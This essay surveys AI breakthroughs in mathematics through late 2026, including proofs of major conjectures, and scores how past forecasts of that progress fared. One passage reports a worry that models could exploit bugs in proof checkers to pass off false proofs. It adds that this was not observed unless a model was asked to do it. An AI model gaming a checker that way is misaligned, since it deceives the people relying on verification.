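Of these people, only Litt had money at stake. In March 2025 he made a bet with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize who had helped to launch FrontierMath. According to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), Litt bet that by 2030 AI would not be able to write papers as good as the best few of 2025, on its own and at a cost comparable to that of human experts. *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), a Manifold market on the bet, gives more exact terms. The papers had to be in number theory and good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals. The AI could use $100,000 of computation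 per paper but no detailed mathematical guidance, and Litt would judge the result.

Litt offered three-to-one odds, which make sense only for someone who puts the chance of AI succeeding below 25%.

Others expected AI to surpass humans at mathematics before it could do most other work. The essay *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written after the Olympiad gold, argued that superhuman mathematics was within reach at modest expense, because computers can check proofs and so provide training signals that don't depend on people. Its author thought a temporary slowdown was possible but didn't expect one. Traders on Manifold were doubtful. In October 2025 they gave a 19% chance to *Superhuman mathematical problem solving before 2030, assuming no AGI yet*, which requires AI to solve any written problem that a team of Fields medallists could solve.

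### The Erdős problems and First Proof

The first big announcement about unsolved problems was a mistake. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who left hundreds of them. *OpenAI claims it solved an 80-year-old math problem* (2026) reports that the model had only found solutions already in the literature. Hassabis and other rivals mocked the claim, and Weil deleted it.

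A test in February 2026 ruled out that kind of mistake. A group of mathematicians called First Proof took ten lemmas (smaller results that help to prove a larger one) from papers they had written but not released, so no model could have found the proofs in the literature. They gave everyone a week to prove the lemmas with AI. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, five of the OpenAI model's proofs appeared to be correct. Aletheia, Google DeepMind's mathematics agent, seemed to get six, though experts disagreed about one of them. Together the two systems solved perhaps eight of the ten. The models also produced thousands of pages of wrong arguments, some with the crucial error hidden in a tedious calculation, so mathematicians had a lot to check.

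Litt said the models did better than he expected. Sixteen months earlier, Lightman of OpenAI had said it would be a breakthrough if a model could prove small lemmas for research mathematicians, which is almost exactly what First Proof tested.

AI was also beginning to solve open problems, but not very hard ones. In an early 2026 interview with Epoch AI, Litt said the few that AI had solved, alone or with help, were about as hard as an easy or middling Olympiad problem. They had probably stayed open because few people had tried them. He told Nature he was puzzled that AI wasn't already making big discoveries, since it had more mathematical knowledge than any person and didn't tire. One limit at the time was that models could write proofs of at most three or four pages.

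By February 2026, a year into the bet, Litt expected to lose it. He had conceded by 10 August, when Be Giant published *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills*. Litt was the judge and would have to pay if he lost, so his concession is good evidence that AI had met the standard.

### Points one unit apart

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, the first famous conjecture to be resolved by AI. The conjecture concerns a question Erdős posed in 1946, which can be understood without advanced mathematics. He asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when a given number of points are drawn on a flat sheet.

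Four points at the corners of a unit square give four pairs at distance 1, since the diagonals are longer. If you push the square over until it forms two equilateral triangles, the shorter diagonal also has length 1. That makes five pairs, the most that four points in a plane can have.

When the number of points is large, a square grid with the right spacing gives many pairs at distance 1. If neighbouring points are one unit apart, each point away from the edge has 4 partners at distance 1. If the grid is finer, so that one unit is five steps, each such point has 12 partners. Four are five steps away along a row or column, and eight are three steps away in one direction and four in the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². If one unit is 65 steps, each has 36 partners. Every pair involves two points, so a large grid of n points has about 2n, 6n or 18n pairs in these three cases.

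Larger grids allow more partners per point, but the number grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n^0.001. Mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do essentially better. They expected that for every positive ε, the best count would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough. Disproving this means showing that, for some fixed ε, there are arrangements with arbitrarily large n whose counts exceed n^(1+ε). The number of partners per point in these arrangements then grows at least as fast as a fixed power of n, so their counts eventually exceed those of grids with the same number of points.

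OpenAI cites a 2005 book that calls the problem possibly the best known in its field. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the model solved it after a straightforward query, and that the experts who commented on the proof called the method "clever" and "elegant". The article judged this to be the first AI proof that would probably have got into a top journal if people had written it without AI. Gowers later pointed out that the model had used some highly non-trivial mathematics developed by people. Human mathematicians also do this, and Gowers thought that nobody should get personal credit for the solution itself.

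### From July to October 2026

Results then came quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, it also published the model's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture says that in any network of points and lines where no single line holds two parts together, a set of loops can be chosen so that every line lies on exactly two of them. In a cube, for example, the outlines of the six faces are such loops, since every edge borders two faces. Noga Alon, a Princeton mathematician, told Scientific American that the conjecture had received considerable attention over the years and that the proof was surprisingly short. Beyond stating the problem, people mainly told the model not to give up.

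On 19 July, Claude Fable 5 disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when one set of polynomial formulas can undo another. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, gave the model the problem at a colleague's suggestion, and several independent mathematicians verified the result.

In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. The equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can develop a point where the equations break down. OpenAI's internal model showed that it can, using a vortex in a fluid under a smooth outside force.

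People disagree about how much of this solution the model found by itself. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, were working on a rival proof. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI turned to the version with an outside force only after hearing about their work. OpenAI has denied all the allegations, according to the magazine's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. If Buckmaster is right, the proof would still be correct, but the model had a valuable hint, since choosing a promising version of a problem can be a large part of solving it.

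In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, which mathematicians came to call "The Drop". *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) counts 706 significant results. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377, most of them from a single prompt. Tao had pictured people and models slowly gaining experience together, and by either count the release was very different from that.

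### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge announced on 20 November 2026 that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The hypothesis concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread out. Primes become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many there are up to any number x. It gives about 37,607,950,281 primes up to a trillion, which is 38,263 more than the true count of 37,607,912,018.

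The hypothesis guarantees that such errors always stay small. If it is true, then for every x above 2,657 the error is less than

√x × ln(x) / 8π.

For a trillion, this limit is about 1.1 million, in a count of nearly 38 billion. Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeros of the zeta function, which control these errors. It says that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood exceptions, have a real part of exactly 1/2. A single zero with a real part of 0.9 would let the error grow roughly like x^0.9 instead of x^0.5. Computers had checked trillions of zeros without finding a counterexample, but there are infinitely many zeros.

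Nobody outside the project seems to have expected a proof so soon. In August an unreleased version of Claude, asked to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis, instead improved a bound in a related question about the zeros from 41.6% to 67.2%. Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic as not expecting the techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis itself. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the problem as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". The proof came three months later from Alpöge, who had examined the August result for Anthropic. It doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's remark, which covered only the August techniques.

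The idea behind the proof comes from an argument that the mathematician Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler relative of the hypothesis. To show that an equation has few solutions, Stepanov built a polynomial that is zero many times over at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution counts ten times, there are at most ten solutions. But counting repeats involves differentiation, and nobody knew how to differentiate whole numbers.

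*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge found a simple setting in which two ideas worked together and guided Claude to the corresponding setting for the hypothesis. Claude then "far outpaced" him. To replace the repeated zeros, it proposed a long chain of theta lifts, an operation from modern number theory. The chain had √X links for a sum of length X, a number that Alpöge thought would astonish other mathematicians.

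Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, and his is the only inside account. But Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* also judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have needed the expertise of the person guiding the model.

He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, without an ordinary paper. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in it. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.) They had checked four things:

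- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
- Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and got the same file.
- Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem at the end was Mathlib's statement and not a similar-looking one.
- Several independent programs checked every step of the proof.

The last check mattered more than it would have a year earlier. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) explains that AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and that some people worried a model might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem. He had not seen a model do this unless asked to. His own checker, con-leche, was one of two that came with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

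Understanding the proof will take much longer than the day it took to check it. Torres notes that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's short outline "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously.

### Exotic spheres

On 4 December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is about when a space that resembles a sphere really is one. Topologists count a lump of clay and a ball as the same shape if the lump can be moulded into the ball without tearing it or gluing parts together. If there are also no creases or corners at any stage, the two shapes are "smoothly" the same.

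The two standards agree for the ordinary two-dimensional surface of a ball, but nobody knew whether they agreed in four dimensions. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) lists the earlier results: Stephen Smale settled dimensions five and up in 1961, Michael Freedman the looser four-dimensional question in 1982, and Grigori Perelman three dimensions in 2002–2003. OpenAI's model found a four-dimensional space that matches the sphere by the looser standard but not by the stricter one, meaning that any way of matching the two has a crease somewhere.

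The Lean proof shows that one such "exotic" sphere exists, which is enough to disprove the conjecture. The six accompanying papers give infinitely many, as GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains.

The papers contain two separate arguments, one of which uses "lasagna modules", which Kim Morrison and two colleagues had invented for studying four-dimensional spaces. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted to see the idea used but noted that only the other argument had a Lean proof so far, and joked that this one might therefore be nonsense. Morrison promptly set up a project to write the missing Lean proof and invited readers to have their AIs work on it. The human share of the result is hard to measure, because people had spent years building the theory before the model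 used it in the argument.

### How the forecasts did

Few of the forecasts came with probabilities. These did, or implied one:

| Forecaster | Event | Probability | Surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litt, March 2025 | AI paper of top-journal quality by 2030 | at most 25% | at least 2 bits |
| Manifold traders, April 2026 | The same | 63% | 0.7 bits |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | Another Millennium problem solved by the end of the year | 10% | 3.3 bits |
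| Claude, November 2026 | Riemann proof within 40 days | 0.05% | 11 bits |

The two-bit surprise understates Litt's error, because AI needed only 17 of the 60 months. If he had spread his 25% evenly over the five years, he would have given the first 17 months about 7%, a surprise of 3.8 bits. The score also doesn't measure how quickly he changed his mind in public.

The superforecasters' 10% estimate, reported by Williams, is harder to excuse than the older forecasts because the question was about an *additional* Millennium problem, so they presumably knew that one had just been solved. On Metaculus, the expected date for the Riemann hypothesis was in the 2040s as late as July and about 2035 just before the proof. Mowshowitz thinks it slightly unfair to judge the forecasters by these dates, since many don't keep their predictions up to date. Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted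 proof in 2050.

Mowshowitz also reports Claude's forecast, which was the worst of all. Claude called any estimate above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Its biggest mistake was not treating the question as evidence, since people are more likely to ask about a proof within 40 days if one has just appeared.

Jung was right, since AI had settled the unit distance and Jacobian conjectures by the time his year ended in July 2026. Besiroglu's forecast also came true, more than three years before its deadline. Borcherds and Tao also did well on a narrower question. In 2024 Borcherds thought AI was close to being able to translate much of human mathematics into formal proofs, and Tao expected mathematicians to be explaining proofs to such a system within about five years. Two years later, Alpöge and Claude had probably written more Lean than people ever had.

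Tao's forecast of three to four years runs until at least late 2027. If unassisted research means proving important new theorems without human help, the unit distance result proved the forecast wrong after about 18 months. If it also includes deciding which questions are worth asking, the forecast is still open, because a person chose the problem in the best-known cases. Borcherds's forecast of ten years may turn out to be far too long. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, already sees the proof as the moment when people realised that AI had overtaken them.

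Litt's "obviously not" was true, although it badly misled any reader who took it to mean "not for many years". A proof came 16 months later, but he had said only that one wasn't *clearly* on the horizon, and the superforecasters' odds suggest that it still wasn't in autumn 2026. Wei's "very far away" can't be defended in this way.

### What thinking time left out

Wei's scale, which compares problems by how long they take a top human, had worked well up to the Olympiad. On this scale, an AIME problem takes ten times as long as a MATH problem, and an Olympiad problem takes ten times as long as an AIME problem. Models came close to full marks on MATH in September 2024 and on the AIME that December, and won Olympiad gold in July 2025, so they advanced to problems that take a hundred times as long in ten months. A research result that takes 1,500 hours is a thousand times longer than an Olympiad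 problem. At the same pace, models would reach that level in another 15 months, in October 2026.

That is a surprisingly good prediction, given that the unit distance result came in May and Navier–Stokes in September. Two intervals are too few to establish a pace, so the match is largely luck. But a problem that takes people a thousand times as long isn't necessarily far from being solved, if the length of human work that models can match is growing tenfold every five months. Wei would have made a better forecast by relying on his scale than on his intuition about it.

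The scale fails for the hardest problems. If mathematicians had spent a total of a thousand working years on the Riemann hypothesis, at 1,500 hours a year, that would be 1.5 million hours. (The thousand years is an invented figure, but probably not too high.) That is another three factors of ten, so the same pace would put the proof in early 2028, more than a year later than it came.

One reason is that most of the hours people spend on a famous problem go into failed attempts. Thousands of people may try the same few ideas, and the proof may still be short, as it was for the cycle double cover conjecture. A model only needs to find an approach that works, however many hours people have spent on ones that don't.

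Mathematicians also spend much of their time learning what is already known. According to Torres, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the Riemann proof draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Hardly anyone could learn all of it in 1,500 hours, but Claude had learned much of it before it started.

Models can also work in parallel. A person who reasons for months may build on an early mistake without noticing, but the proof checker Lean can catch a model's errors at each step, so the model can keep going for millions of lines. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI result on 6 October and ends with the finished proof on 16 November. That is 41 days, or 984 hours, although he had worked with Claude for months and has not said how many copies ran at once.

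Models still solved problems in roughly the order of their difficulty for humans. They solved Olympiad-level open problems before famous conjectures, and they seem to have needed an expert's guidance to solve the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture, when they needed only a prompt for others.

### Solving problems and understanding them

Many mathematicians reply that solving problems was never the whole of their work. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) opens with a line from the geometer Bill Thurston: "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." Bessis describes announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk, as he was leaving academia, in the hope that a younger mathematician would write it up. Nobody did, and he came to think that by claiming the result he had removed other mathematicians'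 reason to write it up.

AI could cause the same trouble on a much larger scale. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed in September that mathematicians had begun using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before writing it up in a form others can follow. If the reward goes to whoever proves a theorem first, and a model is always first, people have less reason to do the slow work of explaining the proof.

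Litt, who had lost his bet by then, developed this worry at a summit that OpenAI held in August. *The End of Mathematics* (Litt, 2026) describes a future in which AI becomes far better than people at mathematics while mathematical progress stalls. Litt stresses that the story isn't a prediction, and says that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who also spoke at the summit, had advised the speakers to put detail before correctness. But Litt told a reporter that there was a chance human expertise in mathematics would be "totally lost" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

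The reply describes mathematics well, but it is a poor defence of the forecasts, because Wei and Litt had been talking about solving problems and expected too little. Thurston's line also doesn't establish that understanding will remain a human speciality. A model that can find a proof may learn to explain it, and Alpöge expects others to simplify his proof massively, perhaps immediately. For now, though, there is still a gap between finding a proof and understanding it. Hexagon, a new site for mathematics papers, asks contributors to disclose how much of their paper they understand.

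### Forecasts now on record

Expectations have since risen. In April 2026, none of the people interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* thought AI would replace mathematicians. That summer, one interviewee in Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* was "quite confident" that AI would very shortly be "robustly superhuman" at what professional mathematicians currently do. He gave no date or test, so his forecast will be as hard to score as the earlier ones.

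After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind it should work for anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. Williams also considers the possibility that the ability doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding, so that a model could solve the hardest problems and still struggle to plan a wedding.

The clearest new forecasts are about P versus NP, the Millennium problem that asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Within a week of the Riemann proof, the chance of a solution before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50% on a real-money prediction market. Mowshowitz thought 5% had been too low but called the jump an overreaction. He also thought the market's 16% chance of a solution in the last 37 days of 2026 was too high. If the year ends without a solution,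 the 16% forecast will receive a logarithmic penalty of only a quarter of a bit.

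## How large the errors were, and what explains them

The table lists probability forecasts for events that have since happened. Two are from Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence. In January 2026 she gave AI an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at that year's Olympiad and a 20% chance of writing, from scratch, a paper fit for a top journal.

| Date | Forecaster | Event | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
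|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2021 | Hypermind | 50.3% on MATH by June 2022 | at most 5% | at least 4.3 |
| Late 2021 | Christiano | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8% | 3.6 |
| Late 2021 | Yudkowsky | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 16% | 2.6 |
| October 2022 | Superforecasters | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| October 2022 | Domain experts | Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 3.5 |
| October 2022 | Superforecasters | MATH score by mid-2025 | 9.3% | 3.4 |
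| October 2022 | Domain experts | MATH score by mid-2025 | 21.4% | 2.2 |
| June 2024 | Greenblatt | Next models much better at ARC-AGI | 80% | 0.3 |
| After o3 | Manifold, 14 traders | 40–45% on FrontierMath at the end of 2025 | 12% | 3.1 |
| March 2025 | Litt | AI paper of top-journal quality by 2030 | at most 25% | at least 2 |
| Mid-2025 | Epoch AI | Language model solves problem 3 or 6, or is creative | 5% | 4.3 |
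| July 2025 | Manifold | Gold at the 2025 Olympiad | 44% | 1.2 |
| January 2026 | Cotra | Hardest problem of the 2026 Olympiad | 80% | 0.3 |
| January 2026 | Cotra | Paper fit for a top journal in 2026 | 20% | 2.3 |
| 2026 | Superforecasters | Another Millennium problem by the end of the year | 10% | 3.3 |
| November 2026 | Claude | Riemann proof within 40 days | 0.05% | 11 |

The last column is not a reliable ranking, because the forecasts of Olympiad gold covered different numbers of contests. Christiano's 8% covered the four Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while the experts' 8.6% covered only three, because the tournament closed in October 2022. If every contest offers the same chance, Christiano's forecast works out at 2.1% per contest and the experts' at 3.0%. Yudkowsky's 16% becomes 4.3%, and the superforecasters' 2.3% becomes 0.8%.

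Manifold's traders were predicting a single contest two weeks away, a year after AI had missed gold by one point. The result surprised them only a little, but that doesn't make them better forecasters than Yudkowsky, who gave his forecast almost four years ahead. Epoch AI's 5% estimate was for a narrower event than winning gold.

The surprise in the FrontierMath row depends on how the question divides the possible scores. On Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?*, 14 traders gave a 12% probability to the five-point range that contained the result and 42% to all scores below 50%. If the question had only been whether the score would stay below 50%, the same beliefs would have led to 1.3 bits of surprise instead of 3.1.

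### The AI Digest survey of 2025

A survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, avoids most of these problems because everyone answered the same questions about the same date. It was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and drew 421 respondents (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, 2025). OpenAI announced o3 partway through the survey.

The respondents were probably more inclined to expect fast progress than the public, or even than AI researchers. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, reports that 73% claimed some experience in AI, most of them five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

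| Measure at the end of 2025 | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
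| Americans who name technology as the top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The pooled median forecast for FrontierMath was almost exactly right, largely because the errors of two groups happened to offset each other. The median of those who answered before o3 was about 30 points too low, and o3 had passed it before 2025 began. The median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. About a third of the people on the leaderboard answered before o3, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

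Cotra made her forecasts a week before o3 and ranked third overall. She overestimated scores on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath, so her low forecast there didn't come from a general tendency to underestimate AI progress.

The respondents were most wrong about revenue, which many assumed would double or triple in a year. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, but tripling a better one, $6.4 billion, still gives only $19.2 billion. Some thought that companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores on Cybench. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear threats to "high", which it did.

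Some respondents added a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On FrontierMath, 76.5% of these ranges contained it, and the average over the five benchmarks was 81%. For revenue, only 58% of the ranges contained the result. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the benchmark results about as well as those who expected them later.

### How the 2026 forecasts are doing

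AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey, closing it on 25 January 2026. Its questions, which run until the end of December, cover benchmarks, revenue, how much AI speeds up work, and public opinion.

Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score* repeats one of the questions. An undated copy of the page shows a 57% chance that the final score will be between 60% and 80%. The copy must predate the summer's results, because it still shows a 3% chance of a score of 30–40%. Claude Fable 5 has since reached 88%. The traders' surprise will be 3.1 bits if the best score is still below 90% at the end of the year, and 4.6 bits if a model passes 90%.

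That comparison is slightly unfair, because Epoch AI corrected the problems in June. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised all scores. The market's rules allow an updated version of comparable difficulty. Metaculus has annulled the Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a set of questions with a September deadline.

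Cotra checked her forecasts in August in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She found mathematics "clearly well ahead" of them, games a bit ahead, and video and practical planning roughly on track. Several systems had solved every Olympiad problem, which settled her 80% forecast. She thought AI had beaten her forecast about a journal paper "in spirit", but readers had objected that models couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper alone. She also warned that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are easier for AI.

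### Testing the explanations

One explanation for the errors is that reasoning models came from a new training method that earlier trends didn't reflect. This fits o3 well but not the first large error, since Minerva used ordinary training on better text. It also only partly excuses the survey's early respondents. They had seen the method in o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, but they underestimated how fast it would improve and still expected a score of around 10% at the end of 2025. For the Olympiad, the new methods for hard-to-verify tasks explain why a language model won gold, but AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had already come within a point of gold without them.

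Test-time compute raised several scores. Voting supplied about 40% of Minerva's improvement over PaLM, but even without it the score would have been far above what forecasters thought likely. Test-time compute may account for much more of the FrontierMath result. OpenAI's lower score for o3 was 10% or less, about what the early respondents expected a year later. If extra computation produced the rise to 25%, the respondents were wrong mostly about how much computation a company would use for a test.

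Forecasters may also have assumed that what is hard for people is hard for machines. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, tested this by comparing models' success rates with the time people need. It found a strong relationship in competitive programming, but a weak one between a video's length and the difficulty of questions about it. On practice AIME problems, human time remained a useful guide to success rates for both weak and strong models. Those times are rough, because a METR researcher estimated them from the exam's format and his own experience of taking it.

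People and models may still find a problem difficult for different reasons. One 2025 AIME problem is to find a point where the parabola y = x² − 4 meets a copy of itself rotated 60° about the origin. A student who notices that the two curves are mirror images in the line y = −√3x, and that the point therefore lies on that line, only has to solve x² − 4 = −√3x. Someone who misses the symmetry has to write out the equation of the rotated curve and do much longer algebra. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* explains that contest time limits reward human shortcuts, whereas models "grind it out". A problem that is hard for people because the longer method takes too much time is therefore much easier for a model.

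FrontierMath is the clearest example of the same mistake. Individual experts could not solve its problems, but Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* estimated that an average team would score about 30%, and that about 52% of the problems would be solved by at least one team. Epoch AI doubted the adjustment behind these figures, because the same method nearly doubled o4-mini's score. Even so, o3's 25% looks less superhuman when compared with a team's score than with that of one mathematician working outside their field.

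Forecasters expected too little spending. In the 2022 tournament, both the experts and the superforecasters thought the most expensive training run in 2030 would cost roughly $100–180 million, as Planned Obsolescence noted the next year. In late 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were together bringing in revenue at a rate of $180 million about every two days. A reader of the tournament's report found that the experts had started with much higher estimates and lowered them after discussion with the superforecasters.

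More money probably explains part of the error over several years. Over one year, the link between money and forecast error is weaker, since the AI Digest respondents underestimated revenue by almost half while forecasting benchmark scores fairly well. In 2022, attention mattered more than money, because few people had tried to get a high score on MATH.

The last explanation, that the benchmarks were easier than their makers believed, accounts for at most part of the error. Guessable answers did help models on FrontierMath, but its faulty problems made high scores harder to reach. If o3 had scored well only because the test was easy, harder problems should have taken AI much longer. Instead, AI reached a gold-medal score at the Olympiad within seven months of o3's result, and the unit distance result came within 17 months. The 2025 Olympiad was also easy, but that raised the cutoff for gold.

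### Extending Wei's ladder

The table helps show whether a simple trend could have predicted gold. It lists the four tests on Wei's scale and dates the first three by when AI scored above 90%.

| Test | Human time | Date | Since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.1 minutes | March 2023 (GPT-4) | – |
| MATH | 1 minute | September 2024 (o1) | 18 months |
| AIME | 10 minutes | December 2024 (o3) | 3 months |
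| IMO | 100 minutes | July 2025 (gold, with 83% of the points) | 7 months |

At the end of December 2024, a forecaster would have known the first three dates. The two steps between them took 21 months, or 10.5 months each on average. Adding 10.5 months to December 2024 gives early November 2025, about four months after that year's contest. Taken literally, the trend therefore implies gold at the next contest, in July 2026. A forecaster who extrapolated only from the latest step, which took three months, would have expected a model to be ready by March 2025.

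So the trend would have made gold in 2025 a serious possibility but not the obvious forecast. The prediction was also extremely sensitive to single results, as the o3 announcement alone moved it two years earlier. On 1 December 2024, before o3, the only completed step had taken 18 months. Two more steps at that pace would have ended in September 2027, which means gold in July 2028.

The result also depends on the threshold. If a score of 50% is enough, the dates are roughly October 2021, June 2022 and September 2024, and the average gap between them is about 17 months. Another gap of that length puts a 50% score at the Olympiad in early 2026, and that score would not have won gold in 2025.

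Wei published the ladder after his model had won, so he already knew which tests would form a neat sequence. The first three tests need only short answers, so the ladder gave no reason to expect that public models would do so badly on the proofs in the American olympiad in March 2025.

METR's figures, which come from a different method, imply a similar rate of progress. METR defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. On practice AIME problems, this horizon was doubling about every three months. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so it would take about ten months, which is close to the ladder's average.

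Five days before OpenAI announced its gold, METR put the horizon for mathematics contests and similar tasks at 50 to 200 minutes. On METR's software tasks, each doubling of a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If that also holds for Olympiad problems of 90 minutes, a model with a 200-minute horizon solves each one with probability 2/3. Its chance of solving at least five out of six is then

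6 × (2/3)⁵ × (1/3) + (2/3)⁶ = 35%.

With a 50-minute horizon, the chance is only 3%. This calculation treats the problems as independent and equally hard, and proofs as no harder than short answers. METR also warned that many of its horizons are longer than the tasks it tested. Still, the upper figure is close to Manifold's price of about 40%. In *Google and OpenAI get 2025 IMO gold*, Mowshowitz quotes a mathematician who thought that, on METR's chart, 1.5-hour problems were "coming right on time". The chart made gold plausible but far from certain.

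### Does AI in mathematics always beat the forecasts?

The first table lists only events that happened, so it is a selected sample. Questions fixed in advance are a better test. Steinhardt's contest and the 2022 tournament both used such questions, so selection can't explain the errors in their forecasts. Both sets of forecasts for MATH were too low, as were the tournament's for Olympiad gold.

People may remember only the forecasts that underestimated progress, but some overestimated it. The forecasts that Steinhardt and Metaculus users made for MATH in 2023 were slightly too high. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved to no, and few people would bring it up as a failed prediction of rapid progress. Outside mathematics, Planned Obsolescence describes a 2016 survey in which machine-learning experts overestimated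 progress in games and robotics but underestimated it in language.

A second objection is that people turn vague remarks into forecasts afterwards. Brown wrote in July 2025 that many had considered Olympiad gold "years away". Mowshowitz reproduces a list of numerical forecasts in which the median date for gold was 2043 as of July 2021, 2029 as of July 2022, 2028 as of July 2023 and 2026 as of July 2024. So "years away" was a fair description of opinion in 2022, but not just before the contest.

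Vague remarks can also influence numerical forecasts. Binksmith and colleagues showed their respondents Tao's comment that FrontierMath's problems were "extremely challenging", and told them that three Fields medallists agreed. Tao's comment is too vague to score for accuracy, but it may have contributed to the low forecasts made before o3.

Hindsight can also make a result seem more predictable than it was. After the gold medals, one commenter wrote that the result "was obviously going to happen", but traders who stood to profit from a correct forecast had put the chance at about 40%.

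The third objection is that some experts expected too much. Glazer thought o3 would easily win gold. The analyst who wrote up the survey for Epoch AI had expected FrontierMath scores to pass 50% clearly in 2025 and thought even 75% a reasonable forecast. He reasoned that models would soon solve most of the undergraduate and graduate problems, which make up three quarters of the set. He later decided that he had relied too much on those easier levels and on o3's sudden jump. Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* shows an estimate of 65.7% from 15 forecasters, though a copy of the page on Metaculus shows 42.4% from 22. *2025 in AI predictions* records one forecast of 75% by the end of the year on Humanity's Last Exam, a different test of expert knowledge, where the result was 37.2%.

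These errors mean that simply raising an expert's forecast is not a reliable correction. Manifold's traders even erred in both directions on the same question. On one Manifold page, 14 traders gave a 38% chance to a FrontierMath score of 65% or more, while on another copy of the page, 113 traders gave a 57% chance to a score below 35%.

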